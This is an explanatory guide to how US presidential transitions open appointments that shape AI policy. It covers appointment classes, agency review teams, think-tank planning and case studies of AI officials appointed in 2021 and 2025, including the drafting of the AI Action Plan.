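# Presidential transitions as an opening for AI policy appointments and influence

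## Which posts open when the president changes, and when

A presidential transition is the planning and handover between one US president and the next. It runs from the spring of an election year into the new president's first months in office. Each major candidate sets up a temporary organisation alongside the campaign to do most of the work. The Presidential Transition Act of 1963, as amended, offers these teams office space and other federal services, subject to conditions. A new president's first tasks include making more than 4,000 appointments and turning campaign promises into a plan for the first 100 to 200 days, according to the *Presidential Transition Guide* (2023), a handbook from the Partnership for Public Service, the nonpartisan nonprofit that runs the Center for Presidential Transition. The presidency will next change hands by 20 January 2029 at the latest, because the Constitution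 bars Donald Trump from being elected to a third term.

People who want to shape AI policy watch that date because a change of president opens a policy window, a limited period in which policy becomes much easier to change. The political scientist John Kingdon popularized the term in the 1980s and treated a new administration as one of the clearest examples. People can prepare for a transition because its date is known, but most windows are hard to foresee. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed a month and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

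Export policy on AI chips shows how much policy can change between administrations. According to 80,000 Hours, the first Trump administration mainly blacklisted individual Chinese firms such as Huawei, the Biden administration restricted whole categories of advanced chips, and in 2025 Trump rolled the broad controls back. The presidents' own views may explain most of these reversals, so the reversals are weak evidence of what any single appointee can do.

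### The four classes of political appointment

Most of the roughly 2 million civilian federal employees are career civil servants. Agencies hire them on merit, and they normally stay when the president changes. The president's team picks political appointees, can dismiss them at any time, and expects them to leave when the administration ends. These appointees fall into four classes.

| Class | Number | Who chooses | Typical posts |
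|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-confirmed | About 1,200 | The president nominates and the Senate votes | Cabinet secretaries, agency heads and their top deputies, most ambassadors |
| Presidential, without confirmation | About 450 | The president, through the White House personnel office | Senior White House aides, seats on boards and commissions |
| Noncareer Senior Executive Service | 770 in January 2026 | The White House personnel office, with some say for the agency | Managers just below the top appointees |
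| Schedule C | 1,835 in January 2026 | As above, once the Office of Personnel Management has authorised the post | Policy advisers, special assistants, agency chiefs of staff |

The first two figures are approximate and come from *Ready to Serve*, the Partnership for Public Service's guide for would-be appointees. The other two are counts of people actually serving, from the Partnership's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*. About two thirds of the posts in the second row are on commissions, boards and similar bodies, many of them part-time, which leaves only perhaps 150 jobs in the president's own offices.

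Schedule C is the most junior class, though some appointees hold real authority in their agencies. It is also the class that has grown, and its January 2026 total is the highest in at least 40 years. No law limits the number, so the next president could fill as many of these posts or let some lapse.

The Senior Executive Service consists of the senior managers who link political appointees to the rest of the workforce. The law reserves about nine tenths of its positions for career officials, which limits the number of noncareer executives. But the limit is based on all positions, including vacant ones, and the number of career executives fell from 8,127 at the end of the Biden administration to 5,837 in January 2026. As a result, political appointees hold 11.7% of the filled positions. Unless career hiring recovers, the team that arrives in 2029 will have fewer experienced managers to rely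 on.

### What the Plum Book lists

The government lists these posts in the Plum Book, which it long printed every four years. The Government Publishing Office's *Plum Book* (2024) covers more than 7,000 leadership and support positions as of 16 July 2024. The database version for that year has more than 8,000, of which about 4,000 are political. The rest are mostly senior career posts, so a listed job will not necessarily open in January 2029.

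The next transition will have no printed edition. *Federal Workforce Data* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, notes that a 2022 law ended the printed book after 1 January 2026. The law requires the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to run a public website instead, according to OPM's *Periodically Listing Updates to Management (PLUM)*. The website's 2025 release listed 10,540 positions in 171 federal bodies.

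The law prescribes eleven pieces of information for each position. Take the under secretary of commerce for industry and security, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that controls exports of advanced AI chips. The entry has to give:

- the department and bureau, the job title and the location;
- the pay system and level, in this case Level III of the Executive Schedule, or $204,000 in *Ready to Serve*;
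- the holder's name and a unique identifier, or, if the post is empty, the name of whoever is acting in it;
- the length and expiry date of the appointment, which do not apply here because an under secretary serves at the president's pleasure.

The site also sorts positions by type of appointment, so a reader can see that this one needs a Senate vote. The entry omits the bureau's role in deciding which chips may go to which countries, and the background the job requires. Harvard Law School's public-interest careers office suggests working out the required background from the careers of people who have held the job. The Center for Presidential Transition publishes sample job descriptions for several hundred Senate-confirmed posts.

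The list is also not a guide to current vacancies. It has a field for them, but the law requires only one update a year, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Precedent abandoned*, and the 2025 release on OPM's *PLUM Reporting* site showed agencies as they stood on 30 June. There is no public list of openings for appointees. GAO also found that the 2025 data omitted at least 130 Senate-confirmed positions, seven entire bodies and some acting officials, and contained duplicates. The site is much more useful for learning how an agency arranges its political posts than for learning who holds them today.

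### The posts that matter most for AI

80,000 Hours recommends a handful of White House offices to people who want to work on AI policy. It also describes the roles of agencies including BIS and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The top posts at these offices and agencies belong to different appointment classes, and a new president can fill some faster than others.

| Office | Bearing on AI | Class of the top post |
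|---|---|---|
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Advises the president and coordinates technology policy across agencies | Director: Senate-confirmed |
| National Security Council | Coordinates security policy, including on AI and chips | National security adviser: presidential, without confirmation |
| Office of Management and Budget | Drafts the budget request and sets rules for agencies' own use of AI | Director: Senate-confirmed |
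| Bureau of Industry and Security | Controls exports of advanced chips | Under secretary: Senate-confirmed |
| CAISI | Evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models | Director: no Senate vote |

CAISI's top post is the least settled of the five, because the Commerce Department appears free to give it to either a political appointee or a career official. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose own director does need confirmation. Below their heads, all five offices mix appointees with career staff, and the National Security Council also borrows many people from other agencies.

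Some less visible posts also matter for AI policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Five Underrated Appointments for the Upcoming Administration* (2024), a think tank's advice to the incoming Trump team, named the BIS under secretary and the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which leads on internet policy. It also named the administrator for federal procurement policy, whose office issues guidance on how agencies buy AI. That post had had no confirmed holder since 2021. A fourth post it named was the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office and serves a ten-year term that does not follow the presidential calendar, although Trump dismissed the librarian in May 2025 before the term ended.

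### Two new employment schedules

The number of posts that turn over in 2029 also depends on two categories that Trump has created or revived. The White House's *Executive Order 14317* (2025) created the first, Schedule G, for political appointees who make or advocate policy. It supplements Schedule C, which covers confidential or policy-determining work. According to Ballotpedia's *Trump executive order creates new federal employee classification for political appointees* (2025), the White House expects Schedule G appointees to leave with the president who appointed them. OPM's *Guidance on Executive Order Creating Schedule G in the Excepted Service* (2025) requires the White House personnel office to review each appointment. The schedule has no cap, but by October 2026 the Partnership for Public Service had found only 25 appointments under it, too few so far to change the total much.

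Schedule Policy/Career is larger and harder to interpret. It makes the holders of career posts that influence policy removable at will. Trump first ordered it in 2020 as Schedule F, Biden revoked it, and Trump restored it on returning to office. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers posts "not normally subject to change as a result of a Presidential transition". The June 2026 order that put it into effect, in the Federal Register (2026), promises hiring on merit and not on political affiliation. These jobs therefore do not formally open when the president changes, but a new president who distrusted their holders could remove them far more easily than before.

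That order moved about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, well short of the 50,000 the administration had first estimated. The law professor Nick Bednar (2026) counted the positions by agency in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*. By his count, two of the offices that matter for AI are more exposed than most. The budget office, with a workforce of 518, had 137 positions on the list, and the Commerce Department, which houses BIS and CAISI, was among the five departments with the most transfers.

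Bednar expects the list to grow, and there are signs that it will. *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026) reported in August that the department was looking for more posts to convert. The same month, the Partnership for Public Service's *Undermining independence and eroding transparency* identified 137 federal job advertisements that mentioned the schedule, some of them for entry-level work. The courts could still block the schedule. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 June, argues that it strips career staff of protections that Congress mandated, and several unions and advocacy groups have sued. The next president could also revoke the schedule, as Biden did with its predecessor.

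### The calendar for 2028–29

The Partnership's guide advises candidates to start planning in April or May of the election year. At this stage a team may have a few dozen members, who collect names for appointments and draft policy plans. Federal support becomes available after the party conventions in the summer of 2028. The law sets target dates for the memoranda of understanding, which are signed agreements on services and access. The target is 1 September for the memorandum with the General Services Administration, which supplies offices and computers, and 1 October for the one with the White House.

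Candidates do not always keep to this timetable. In 2024 Trump named transition chairs only on 16 August, and Kamala Harris, who entered the race late, named hers on 23 August. *The 2024-25 Presidential Transition* (Monti, Blachman and Haddad, 2025) also records that Trump's team did not sign an agreement with the White House until 26 November, three weeks after the election. By then, outside groups had been preparing policies and lists of people for years, so the formal start date was a poor guide to when the choices began.

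Election day is 7 November 2028, and the inauguration follows 74 days later. In that time the winning team sends agency review teams to study the departments and chooses the cabinet and senior White House staff. The team can grow past 1,000 staff and volunteers. If there is no clear winner after five days, both candidates' teams receive federal services. Congress added that rule after the disputed 2020 election, when Biden's team waited three weeks for access.

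On 20 January 2029 White House aides can start work, and the new White House personnel office takes over hiring. Posts that need no Senate vote then fill quickly. The second Trump administration made 1,121 Schedule C and noncareer executive appointments by the end of March 2025 and another 926 by the end of June. The Biden administration made 1,113 by the end of March 2021, then slowed down. Both hired fastest in their first ten weeks. A new president without Trump's ready-made lists of candidates might hire at a pace closer to Biden's. Hiring continues throughout the term as appointees leave and are replaced.

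### Why confirmed posts fill slowly

Senate-confirmed posts take longer to fill. By the end of the Biden administration, confirmation took 193 days on average. At that pace, a nomination that reached the Senate on inauguration day would be confirmed on 1 August 2029, more than six months into the term.

That figure combines several waits. The FBI checks a candidate's background and the Office of Government Ethics looks for financial conflicts of interest. A Senate committee then sends questions, usually holds a hearing and votes. After that, the nominee waits for time on the Senate floor, where a single senator can block quick approval by unanimous consent. With some 1,200 posts to fill, cabinet secretaries go before under secretaries. Late paperwork adds to the delay. Trump's team did not sign its agreement with the Justice Department until 4 December 2024, so the FBI could not begin checking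 future appointees before then.

The average may overstate the wait in 2029. In September 2025 the Republican majority changed Senate practice so that one vote can confirm a batch of nominees below cabinet rank. This shortens the wait for a confirmation vote but not the earlier stages. Until a nominee takes office, an acting official usually runs the office. Acting officials may well be deciding on chip exports in the spring of 2029, when White House aides will have been in their jobs since January.

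### When the same party keeps the White House

All this also applies, though less strongly, if another Republican wins in 2028, because a new president from the same party still wants to choose their own team. Although Harris was the sitting vice-president in 2024, her transition team had built a large operation to vet personnel before the election, and she had already picked a new White House chief of staff. A new secretary also tends to bring new advisers, so changes at the top lead to changes lower down.

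The turnover is slower, though. The Partnership leaves George H. W. Bush out of its comparison of presidents' first years because so many of his early appointees in 1989 were holdovers from the Reagan administration. His administration did not reach its peak of 1,783 Schedule C appointees until December of its third year.

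## What agency review teams and outside planners do

A new president's team has to learn about more than 100 federal agencies before it can run them. This work, called agency review, tends to need more people than any other part of a transition. In Mitt Romney's 2012 transition, the agency review group was the largest, with 250 members by election day. A policy specialist who is not close to the candidate probably has the best chance of joining a transition through agency review.

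### How a team does its work

The Partnership for Public Service advises candidates to appoint a head of agency review in late spring and a team leader for each agency by July or August. The team leaders then recruit the other members. Romney's leaders chose their own members, and the campaign did not vet them. Barack Obama's leaders in 2008 also recruited their own members, but a central group checked the names. A specialist who hopes to serve therefore needs to be known before the election to a team leader or to someone the leader would ask.

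At this stage the teams work from public sources, because they can have almost no contact with the agencies. Each of Obama's teams wrote a two-page summary for the candidate and a 20-page paper on the issues to investigate after the election. Each team also collected all of Obama's promises relevant to its agency. Romney's transition and Trump's in 2016 adopted the same two formats.

After the election a smaller group, often called a landing team, goes into the agency. The transition must first give the White House each member's name. Under the agreement that Biden's team signed with the Trump White House in September 2020, the transition chair also had to confirm in writing that each member had met the law's disclosure requirements, had accepted the transition's code of ethics, and had no conflict of interest that ruled out the assigned work. The law requires transitions to publish members'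 names, their latest employers and any source of funding for their work, but only if the transition accepts federal services, a condition that became important in 2024.

Lobbyists face further limits. Obama barred them from the transition altogether, according to political scientist Heath Brown's *Lobbying the New President* (2012), and Romney's team kept registered lobbyists off its landing teams.

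To see classified papers, a member needs a security clearance, a reason to know the contents and a signed nondisclosure agreement. The Partnership suggests applying for clearances in August or September. Most of Obama's teams had no access to classified papers. To see other non-public papers, members had to sign a statement that the matter would not directly affect their financial interests. Someone with shares in a chipmaker might therefore have had to stay away from files on export controls.

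Officials from the budget office and the General Services Administration (GSA) introduce the team to the agency's transition director, a senior career official. The first meeting should settle the team's goals, the briefings it wants and the people it should contact, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Agency Transition Guide* (2023). Biden's team began by giving the Department of Homeland Security more than 100 questions.

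Review teams then conduct interviews. At the largest agencies, Obama's teams planned to question political leaders, career managers, and budget and personnel officers. At the smallest, they could do much of the work by phone and email. The teams could not accept personnel files, confidential legal advice or non-public details of enforcement cases. Draft strategy papers for the largest agencies were due on 26 November 2008, only 17 days after the instructions went out. Each team at those agencies had to produce four documents.

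| Document | Contents | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary, 2 pages | The agency's priorities and problems in light of the campaign's promises | The incoming agency head, other agency heads, White House policy councils |
| Strategy paper, up to 25 pages | The big decisions ahead and the options for each | The incoming agency head and senior staff |
| User's manual | Organisation, staff, budget, technology, pending laws and rules | Senior managers, with sections for the personnel, technology and budget teams |
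| Budget memo | Information for the next budget | The team preparing the president's budget |

The page limits exist because agency leaders had found earlier reports too long to be useful, and Obama's organisers thought nobody would read a strategy paper of more than 25 pages. Team members also brief the incoming head in person, which the Partnership considers much more effective than a memo alone.

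### What a volunteer can and cannot influence

Obama's organisers told members that agency review was "a service function" and that their job was "not to create policy". Members could not try to influence an agency's decisions, or even appear to approve of them, because George W. Bush was still president. They also needed permission to talk to the press.

Agency review teams decided which issues were urgent enough for a short paper and set out the options. They could also suggest which current appointees should stay for a while and which posts to fill first. For example, a reviewer at the Commerce Department could flag a chip rule that needed a decision in the first month, but the new secretary and the White House would make that decision. In 2020 the reviewers were closer to policy than usual because Biden's transition grouped its agency review and policy teams together.

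Obama's reviewers had instructions to listen to outside groups, take notes and tell anyone who recommended a job candidate to contact the personnel team. Each review team also had outside advisers who reduced interest groups' submissions to one page, so an AI policy group that sent in a long report could expect the reviewers to see a summary of it.

The work sometimes goes unused even when the candidate wins. After the 2016 election, Trump replaced the leaders of his transition, and the new leaders set aside much of what the teams had prepared.

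Obama's organisers warned landing-team members that serving would give them no advantage in getting a job in the administration, but about 58% of the members named on the transition's website later served under Obama, according to the Partnership for Public Service. The Partnership also describes agency review as an unstated way of preparing future appointees for office. The volunteer work may not have earned members these jobs, though, because the transition had picked people whose expertise and connections would have made them strong candidates anyway. The 58% figure also comes without a comparison to similar people who did not serve.

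### The Biden teams of 2020

Biden's transition announced its review teams on 10 November 2020, a week after the election, according to Ballotpedia's *Joe Biden presidential transition*. About 500 people served on about 40 teams, which could cover more than 180 agencies. Talking Points Memo's *Biden-Harris Transition Names Agency Review Teams* has the full list, with each person's most recent employer and source of funding. Only eight people were on the transition's payroll. The rest were volunteers, which favours people whose employers will release them for two months.

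Six of the teams covered the White House offices and departments that matter most for AI or for the government's own technology.

| Team | Members | Leader and most recent employer |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | 8 | Cristin Dorgelo, Association of Science and Technology Centers |
| National Security Council | 15 | Jeff Prescott, National Security Action |
| Office of Management and Budget | 9 | Martha Coven, Princeton University |
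| Department of Defense | 23 | Kathleen Hicks, Center for Strategic and International Studies |
| Department of Commerce | 21 | Geovette Washington, University of Pittsburgh |
| United States Digital Service | 2 | Matt Bailey, PEN America |

Nine of the defence team's 23 members came from four think tanks: the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the RAND Corporation, the Center for a New American Security and New America. The Commerce team had to cover oceans, weather, trade and the census as well as chip exports and technical standards. Its members came from a wider range of organisations, including universities, law firms, state governments and environmental groups, but none came from an AI developer.

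A few people covered several science and technology offices. Nicole Wong and Pav Singh sat on both the OSTP and National Security Council teams. Kei Koizumi and Mahlet Mesfin covered both OSTP and the National Science Foundation, a major funder of AI research that the transition had placed under arts and humanities. Someone with a proposal on AI research would have needed to reach only a handful of people. The list gives only each person's latest job, so it omits some relevant experience. Wong appears as self-employed but had been deputy US chief technology officer under Obama.

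Several review team members moved into senior posts. Ballotpedia lists Linda Thomas-Greenfield, who led the State Department team, as Biden's ambassador to the United Nations, and Isabel Guzman, from the Small Business Administration team, as head of that agency. On inauguration day, Katy Kale, who led the GSA team, became the agency's acting head, and Regina LaBelle, from the drug policy team, became acting head of the drug policy office. These moves are consistent with the transition using agency review to try out people it already had in mind.

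### How the 2024–25 transition departed from the model

Trump's team went without much of this. It never signed the agreement under which GSA provides money, offices and computers. It signed the agreements with the White House and the Justice Department only in late November and early December, and its reviewers began to reach agencies only in mid-December. Monti and colleagues estimate that the reviewers lost roughly six weeks of work with the agencies because of the delay.

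The main obstacle was disclosure. GSA officials said signing would only settle which services were available, and the disclosure rules would apply once the team used them. Trump's team wanted certainty that it would not have to reveal its funding or its reviewers' names. It paid for its own offices and used private computer systems instead.

As a result, the public did not learn who was reviewing each agency or who was paying for the transition. An AI policy group could have looked up the Commerce team in 2020 but not in 2024. GSA gave names to the agencies, but some agencies reported approaches from people who were not on the lists, including some who said they belonged to the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative. Agency officials also struggled to tell real requests from false ones because transition members wrote from several private email domains.

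A small circle around Trump directed the transition, largely from his Florida residence. They picked trusted aides, who picked others, and they valued loyalty and communication skills. Ordinary members and volunteers saw little of what the leaders or other groups were doing. Knowing one of the trusted aides was therefore probably more useful than knowing an agency well.

The late start did less harm than it might have, because many reviewers had worked in the same agencies during Trump's first term. Career officials found them well informed and already knew some of them. The transition team also chose people quickly despite the late start. By inauguration day it had announced 163 appointees, fewer than Biden's 230 but more than any other recent president-elect.

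Harris's team followed the usual model more closely. Yohannes Abraham, who had been executive director of Biden's transition, led a mix of former officials, transition veterans and longtime Harris staff. The team signed the GSA agreement on 19 September, later than the law recommends, partly because GSA offers both candidates the same terms and Trump's team was still negotiating. It also began sending Harris memos on policy and decision-making that month. The team was smaller than Biden's and had 107 days between her selection and the election, but its review teams were ready to enter the agencies by election day. They did not enter because Harris lost.

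The next president-elect could follow either example. Monti and colleagues recommend that Congress require every transition team to publish its reviewers' names by the day after the election, even if the team declines federal services. Without such a law, a team that raises enough private money could again keep the names secret.

### Think tanks that plan years ahead

Trump's team could start late because its allies had already done preparatory work. Veterans of his first term spent years at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), the Heritage Foundation and the Center for Renewing America, studying what had worked and what had failed. They wrote policies and plans for carrying them out, trained future appointees and built databases of candidates. AFPI's staff drafted action plans in many policy areas and passed them to the transition team, which many of the same staff had joined.

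At least 73 AFPI alumni were working in the administration by May 2025. That is a small number compared with the roughly 2,000 Schedule C and noncareer executive appointments the administration had made by the end of June, but AFPI was especially well represented in the cabinet. Nine cabinet members had strong ties to it, including its former chair, Linda McMahon, who co-chaired the transition and then became education secretary.

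Heritage's Project 2025, a detailed plan for the next Republican administration, drew far more public attention than AFPI's work, and Trump disowned it during the campaign. Monti and colleagues conclude that AFPI had much more influence on the transition itself. It is harder to say which group had more influence on policy. Russell Vought, who helped write Project 2025 and founded the Center for Renewing America, returned to run the budget office, which sets the rules for agencies' use of AI.

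In December 2024, Brown discussed the rivalry with Grossmann (2024) in *What the Trump nominations and transition foretell*, a podcast from the Niskanen Center think tank. Brown first said that AFPI "has won the transition", then added that in some ways AFPI and Heritage had both won, because both had placed people with extensive plans. Brown thought Trump rejected Heritage's style and tone more than its ideas. Candidates dislike seeing others plan their presidency in public. If that is right, a group with AI proposals for 2029 may do better to circulate them quietly among likely appointees than to publish them as a programme for a particular candidate.

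Presidential candidates relied on outside groups before Trump. Heritage played a similar part for Ronald Reagan in 1980, the Center for American Progress helped Obama in 2008, and Heritage supplied dozens of people to Trump's transition in 2016. Monti and colleagues expect future candidates to rely on outside groups even more. Outside plans let the second Trump administration issue executive orders at a record early pace. Such plans can also be much more modest than Project 2025, like the Foundation for American Innovation's list of underrated posts.

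Prewritten plans save time, but Monti and colleagues warn that those written without the knowledge of current officials may have blind spots. AI policy may be especially prone to this because the technology changes so fast. A plan for CAISI written in 2027 could miss what its staff later learned from testing newer models. Agency review could catch such mistakes, but only if the reviewers arrive early enough and the new leaders are willing to change the plan.

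In an op-ed during Romney's campaign, Brown urged him to name the think tanks likely to help plan the transition. Each would then have to choose between offering impartial advice and acting as "just another well-positioned interest group".

### Whether access to a transition changes policy

Brown has studied this question in two books. One of them, *Lobbying the New President*, draws on interviews with more than 40 leaders of interest groups and transitions, a survey of 300 groups and an analysis of 300 of their letters. Brown wanted to know whether the roles of Heritage in 1980 and the Center for American Progress in 2008 were part of a pattern, or whether presidents had shielded themselves from outside influence. These methods are well suited to showing who lobbied and how, but weaker at showing whether a president would have done the same thing without the lobbying.

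For the second book, *Roadblocked*, Brown interviewed about 80 members of Biden's transition, from people who met the president-elect to volunteers who worked a couple of hours a week. Brown also followed two coalitions that lobbied the transition after the protests of summer 2020. One had campaigned since the 1980s for a federal commission to study reparations for slavery, and the other wanted a commission on racial justice more broadly. The racial justice groups got more meetings, and the transition asked them for information. Brown told Grossmann that both coalitions thought they had won and waited for an executive order on Biden's first day. Neither coalition got an order, and four years later neither had its commission.

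In this case, neither the coalitions' meetings nor their own sense of how well they were doing was a good guide to results. This is only one case, on a divisive subject, and a narrower request, such as more staff for testing AI models, might meet less resistance. But an AI policy group should not treat a friendly meeting with a transition team as a sign that the new president will act.

Brown's interviews suggest that some of the important bargaining took place before the transition began. When Bernie Sanders left the 2020 race, he and Biden set up a joint task force that agreed on policy recommendations across the party. Transition members often told Brown that the task force had set the tone for their own work.

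The interviews also suggest that participants influenced appointments, although they may overrate their own part. The final candidates for a post often included one the team considered progressive and one from another wing of the party. When members heard that someone they opposed might get a job, they sometimes collected damaging material about the person and quietly shared it across the team to block the choice.

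## How AI posts were filled after the 2020 and 2024 elections

Biden and Trump both had technology advisers working in the White House within days of taking office, while their OSTP directors waited months for a Senate vote. Six of the ten officials below had served an earlier administration in some capacity. Three of the other four, David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Dean Ball, joined in 2025 from venture capital and policy research.

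| Official | Post | Previous workplace | Start, in weeks after inauguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne Neuberger | Deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology | National Security Agency | January 2021 (under 2) |
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior director for technology, National Security Council | Georgetown University | January 2021 (under 2) |
| Alondra Nelson | Deputy director, OSTP | Institute for Advanced Study | January 2021 (under 2) |
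| Jason Matheny | Technology posts at both the National Security Council and OSTP | Georgetown University | March 2021 (about 7) |
| Eric Lander | Director, OSTP | Broad Institute | June 2021 (19) |
| David Sacks | White House AI and crypto "czar" | Craft Ventures | January 2025 (under 2) |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior policy adviser for AI, OSTP | Andreessen Horowitz | By February 2025 (about 5 at most) |
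| Lynne Parker | Counselor to the director, OSTP | University of Tennessee | By February 2025 (about 5 at most) |
| Michael Kratsios | Director, OSTP | Scale AI | March 2025 (9) |
| Dean Ball | Senior policy adviser for AI, OSTP | Mercatus Center | April 2025 (about 12) |

### Biden's technology team

Biden created Neuberger's post, which she took after running cybersecurity at the National Security Agency. Chhabra had worked on Obama's National Security Council staff. Matheny had led the intelligence agencies' research arm and sat on a national commission on AI that Congress set up in 2018.

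Chhabra and Matheny both came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded two years earlier. Two more of its researchers, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan, joined the White House technology staff. The centre had published detailed work on AI, China and chip supply chains when few others in Washington had, which probably helped all four get their posts. Chhabra and Matheny presumably also benefited from contacts they had kept from the Obama years.

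Biden announced his choice of Lander and Nelson for OSTP five days before the inauguration. Lander had co-chaired Obama's council of science advisers, but the Senate did not confirm him until 28 May. In the meantime Kei Koizumi, one of Biden's agency reviewers, ran the office as acting director. His place on a review team led directly to a science policy post, although he had also worked at OSTP under Obama.

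Few of these appointees worked on Biden's main AI policy, the executive order he signed in October 2023, nearly a year after the release of ChatGPT. By then Lander, Matheny and Nelson had left the White House, Buchanan had become the White House special adviser for AI, and OSTP had a new director, Arati Prabhakar. Someone who missed the 2021 transition could still have joined in time to work on the order.

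### Trump's choices in 2025

Trump announced Sacks on 5 December 2024 and the other three on 22 December. Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host, had hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco that June. His post as czar was part-time and did not require Senate confirmation.

Krishnan had worked at Microsoft, Facebook and X, according to TechTarget's *Trump's tech policy appointments ready to unleash AI*, and Trump said Krishnan would work closely with Sacks. Brady (2026) writes in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* that Krishnan's support for skilled immigration angered part of Trump's coalition. Krishnan took the job anyway, so public opposition from the president's own side does not always prevent an appointment.

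Kratsios and Parker had more conventional backgrounds. Kratsios was US chief technology officer in Trump's first term and led the work on the administration's 2019 AI order. Doug Calidas of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation told TechTarget that Kratsios had Trump's confidence, having stayed all four years. Parker was deputy chief technology officer under both Trump and Biden and the first director of the government's National AI Initiative Office.

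Kratsios is also the only one of the four known to have had a role in the transition. Press reports in November 2024 named him and Gail Slater, an adviser to JD Vance, as leaders of its technology policy work, and both then received senior posts. Trump's transition never published a list of members that would show whether Sacks, Krishnan and Parker also took part.

The Senate confirmed Kratsios on 25 March 2025, 64 days after the inauguration, compared with 128 days for Lander. Parker was also to be executive director of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. Appointments to the council took far longer, and Trump did not name its first members until March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026).

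### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

Ball's case is the most useful for a policy writer who wants to enter government, because he has described the job in detail. Before 2025 he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and wrote *Hyperdimensional*, a newsletter on AI policy. In November 2024 he published a roadmap for the new administration to take AI safety seriously. He described what followed in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview recorded a few weeks after he left the White House.

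Ball did not say there who first approached him about the OSTP job. His newsletter had made his views easy to find, but a personal contact may have mattered as much. He said the White House personnel office tests every candidate's loyalty. In his experience, it also tested whether candidates could predict the president's position on subjects they had never discussed with him, such as legal liability for harm caused by AI.

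OSTP has no large budget to hand out and cannot give agencies orders. Ball expected to need a promotion to get anything done, but found that titles below the top rank hardly mattered compared with being someone colleagues wanted in meetings. He sought advice from former OSTP staff of every administration back to Bill Clinton's second term and visited the agencies he would work with most.

Ball's influence came mainly from drafting the AI Action Plan, a federal strategy for AI. In its first days, the administration gave OSTP the lead on the plan, and Ball was personally responsible for the text for most of the process. When agencies asked for conflicting changes, he decided what the text would say.

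The draft was about three quarters of the way to its final form by late April, within weeks of Ball's arrival, because he had done most of the research before he joined. He spent most of the next two and a half months winning over the agencies. Other White House offices received the whole draft about a month before it was due out, but the agencies saw it in full only at the last minute. Until then, Ball sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, to limit leaks and to stop officials commenting on subjects outside their work. This meant between 20 and 40 separate negotiations. The Commerce Department saw almost everything because the draft mentioned it so often. Ball also used AI models to predict agencies' objections.

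People outside government also had some influence. OSTP's request for comments drew just over 10,000 responses, and Ball found a small share of them extremely useful, including specific proposals on power for data centres. Others, such as those from dairy farmers' groups, raised subjects he had never considered, but he left out a section on agriculture because he had too few ideas he felt sure of.

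Ball also had some luck. In late May Marco Rubio, who was running both the National Security Council and the State Department, reorganised the council, and much of its AI work passed to OSTP and so to Ball. OSTP then had 25 or 30 staff, compared with about 150 under Biden, according to a figure Ball had heard, so one adviser could take on work that a larger staff would have divided.

The administration released the plan on 23 July 2025, with the president, the vice-president and five cabinet secretaries at the launch. It contained more than 90 recommendations, most of which agencies could carry out under existing law and existing budgets. Agencies that had needed persuading began asking OSTP for its views.

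Ball left in August, about four months after he started. Carrying out the plan required people with long-standing relationships in the agencies, especially the intelligence agencies, and he thought his own strength was communication. He had also concluded that the White House was a poor place to develop new policy. "You have to come in with ideas fully baked," he told Statecraft. He then moved to the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that had published the list of underrated appointments.

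### What changed in 2025 and what survived

Biden's AI policies did not all end on the same day. The main changes took six months.

| Date in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump repeals Biden's October 2023 order on AI |
| 23 January | A new order calls for an action plan within 180 days and a rewrite of the budget office's AI rules within 60 |
| 3 April | Budget office memo M-25-21 replaces Biden's M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI |
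| 13 May | The Commerce Department announces the end of Biden's "diffusion rule", which would have set limits on chip exports country by country |
| 3 June | The Commerce Department turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI |
| 23 July | The AI Action Plan appears with three executive orders, one of which repeals Biden's order on data centres on federal land |

M-25-21 kept several parts of the old system despite the repeal in January. Agencies still had to have a chief AI officer and publish lists of how they used AI. M-24-10 had set separate safeguards for uses that affected safety and uses that affected people's rights. M-25-21 combined these into one category of "high-impact" uses, for which agencies still had to test systems beforehand, assess their effects, monitor them and provide human oversight. It dropped the specific requirements to look for and reduce discrimination. The requirement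 to list AI uses was originally Trump's own policy, from an order he signed in December 2020.

The AI Safety Institute also survived, renamed CAISI. It kept testing models, with more attention to national security and foreign systems, and the Action Plan gave it more evaluations to run. A new president could easily have abolished the institute, because no law specifically protected it.

### How much the appointees explain

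These appointees had little to do with the repeal of Biden's order, which almost any staff would have carried out. Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel it on his first day back in office, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. He revoked the order on inauguration day, nine weeks before the Senate confirmed Kratsios and about three months before Ball arrived.

The appointees did not choose the main themes. Calidas told TechTarget that AI, quantum computing and semiconductors would be priorities for any president because the agenda follows engineers' progress, and that the White House mainly decides what role the government will play. The president's instruction for the Action Plan was very broad, and Ball summed it up as achieving American dominance in AI.

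The instruction was so broad that the drafters had a lot of room. Biden had issued a long order on using federal land for data centres, but Ball played the idea down because he did not think a lack of land was holding back construction and he disliked the politics of it. Another drafter could have kept Biden's emphasis without breaking any of Trump's promises. The plan also recommended exploring ways to verify where advanced chips are, which Ball called one of its more controversial parts.

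Most of this evidence comes from Ball himself, and people tend to remember their own part best. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, credits Krishnan with shaping the same plan. Both accounts may be right, since a plan with 90 recommendations could have had several influential authors. But it is hard to tell which recommendations the plan would have lacked if either of them had stayed in the private sector.

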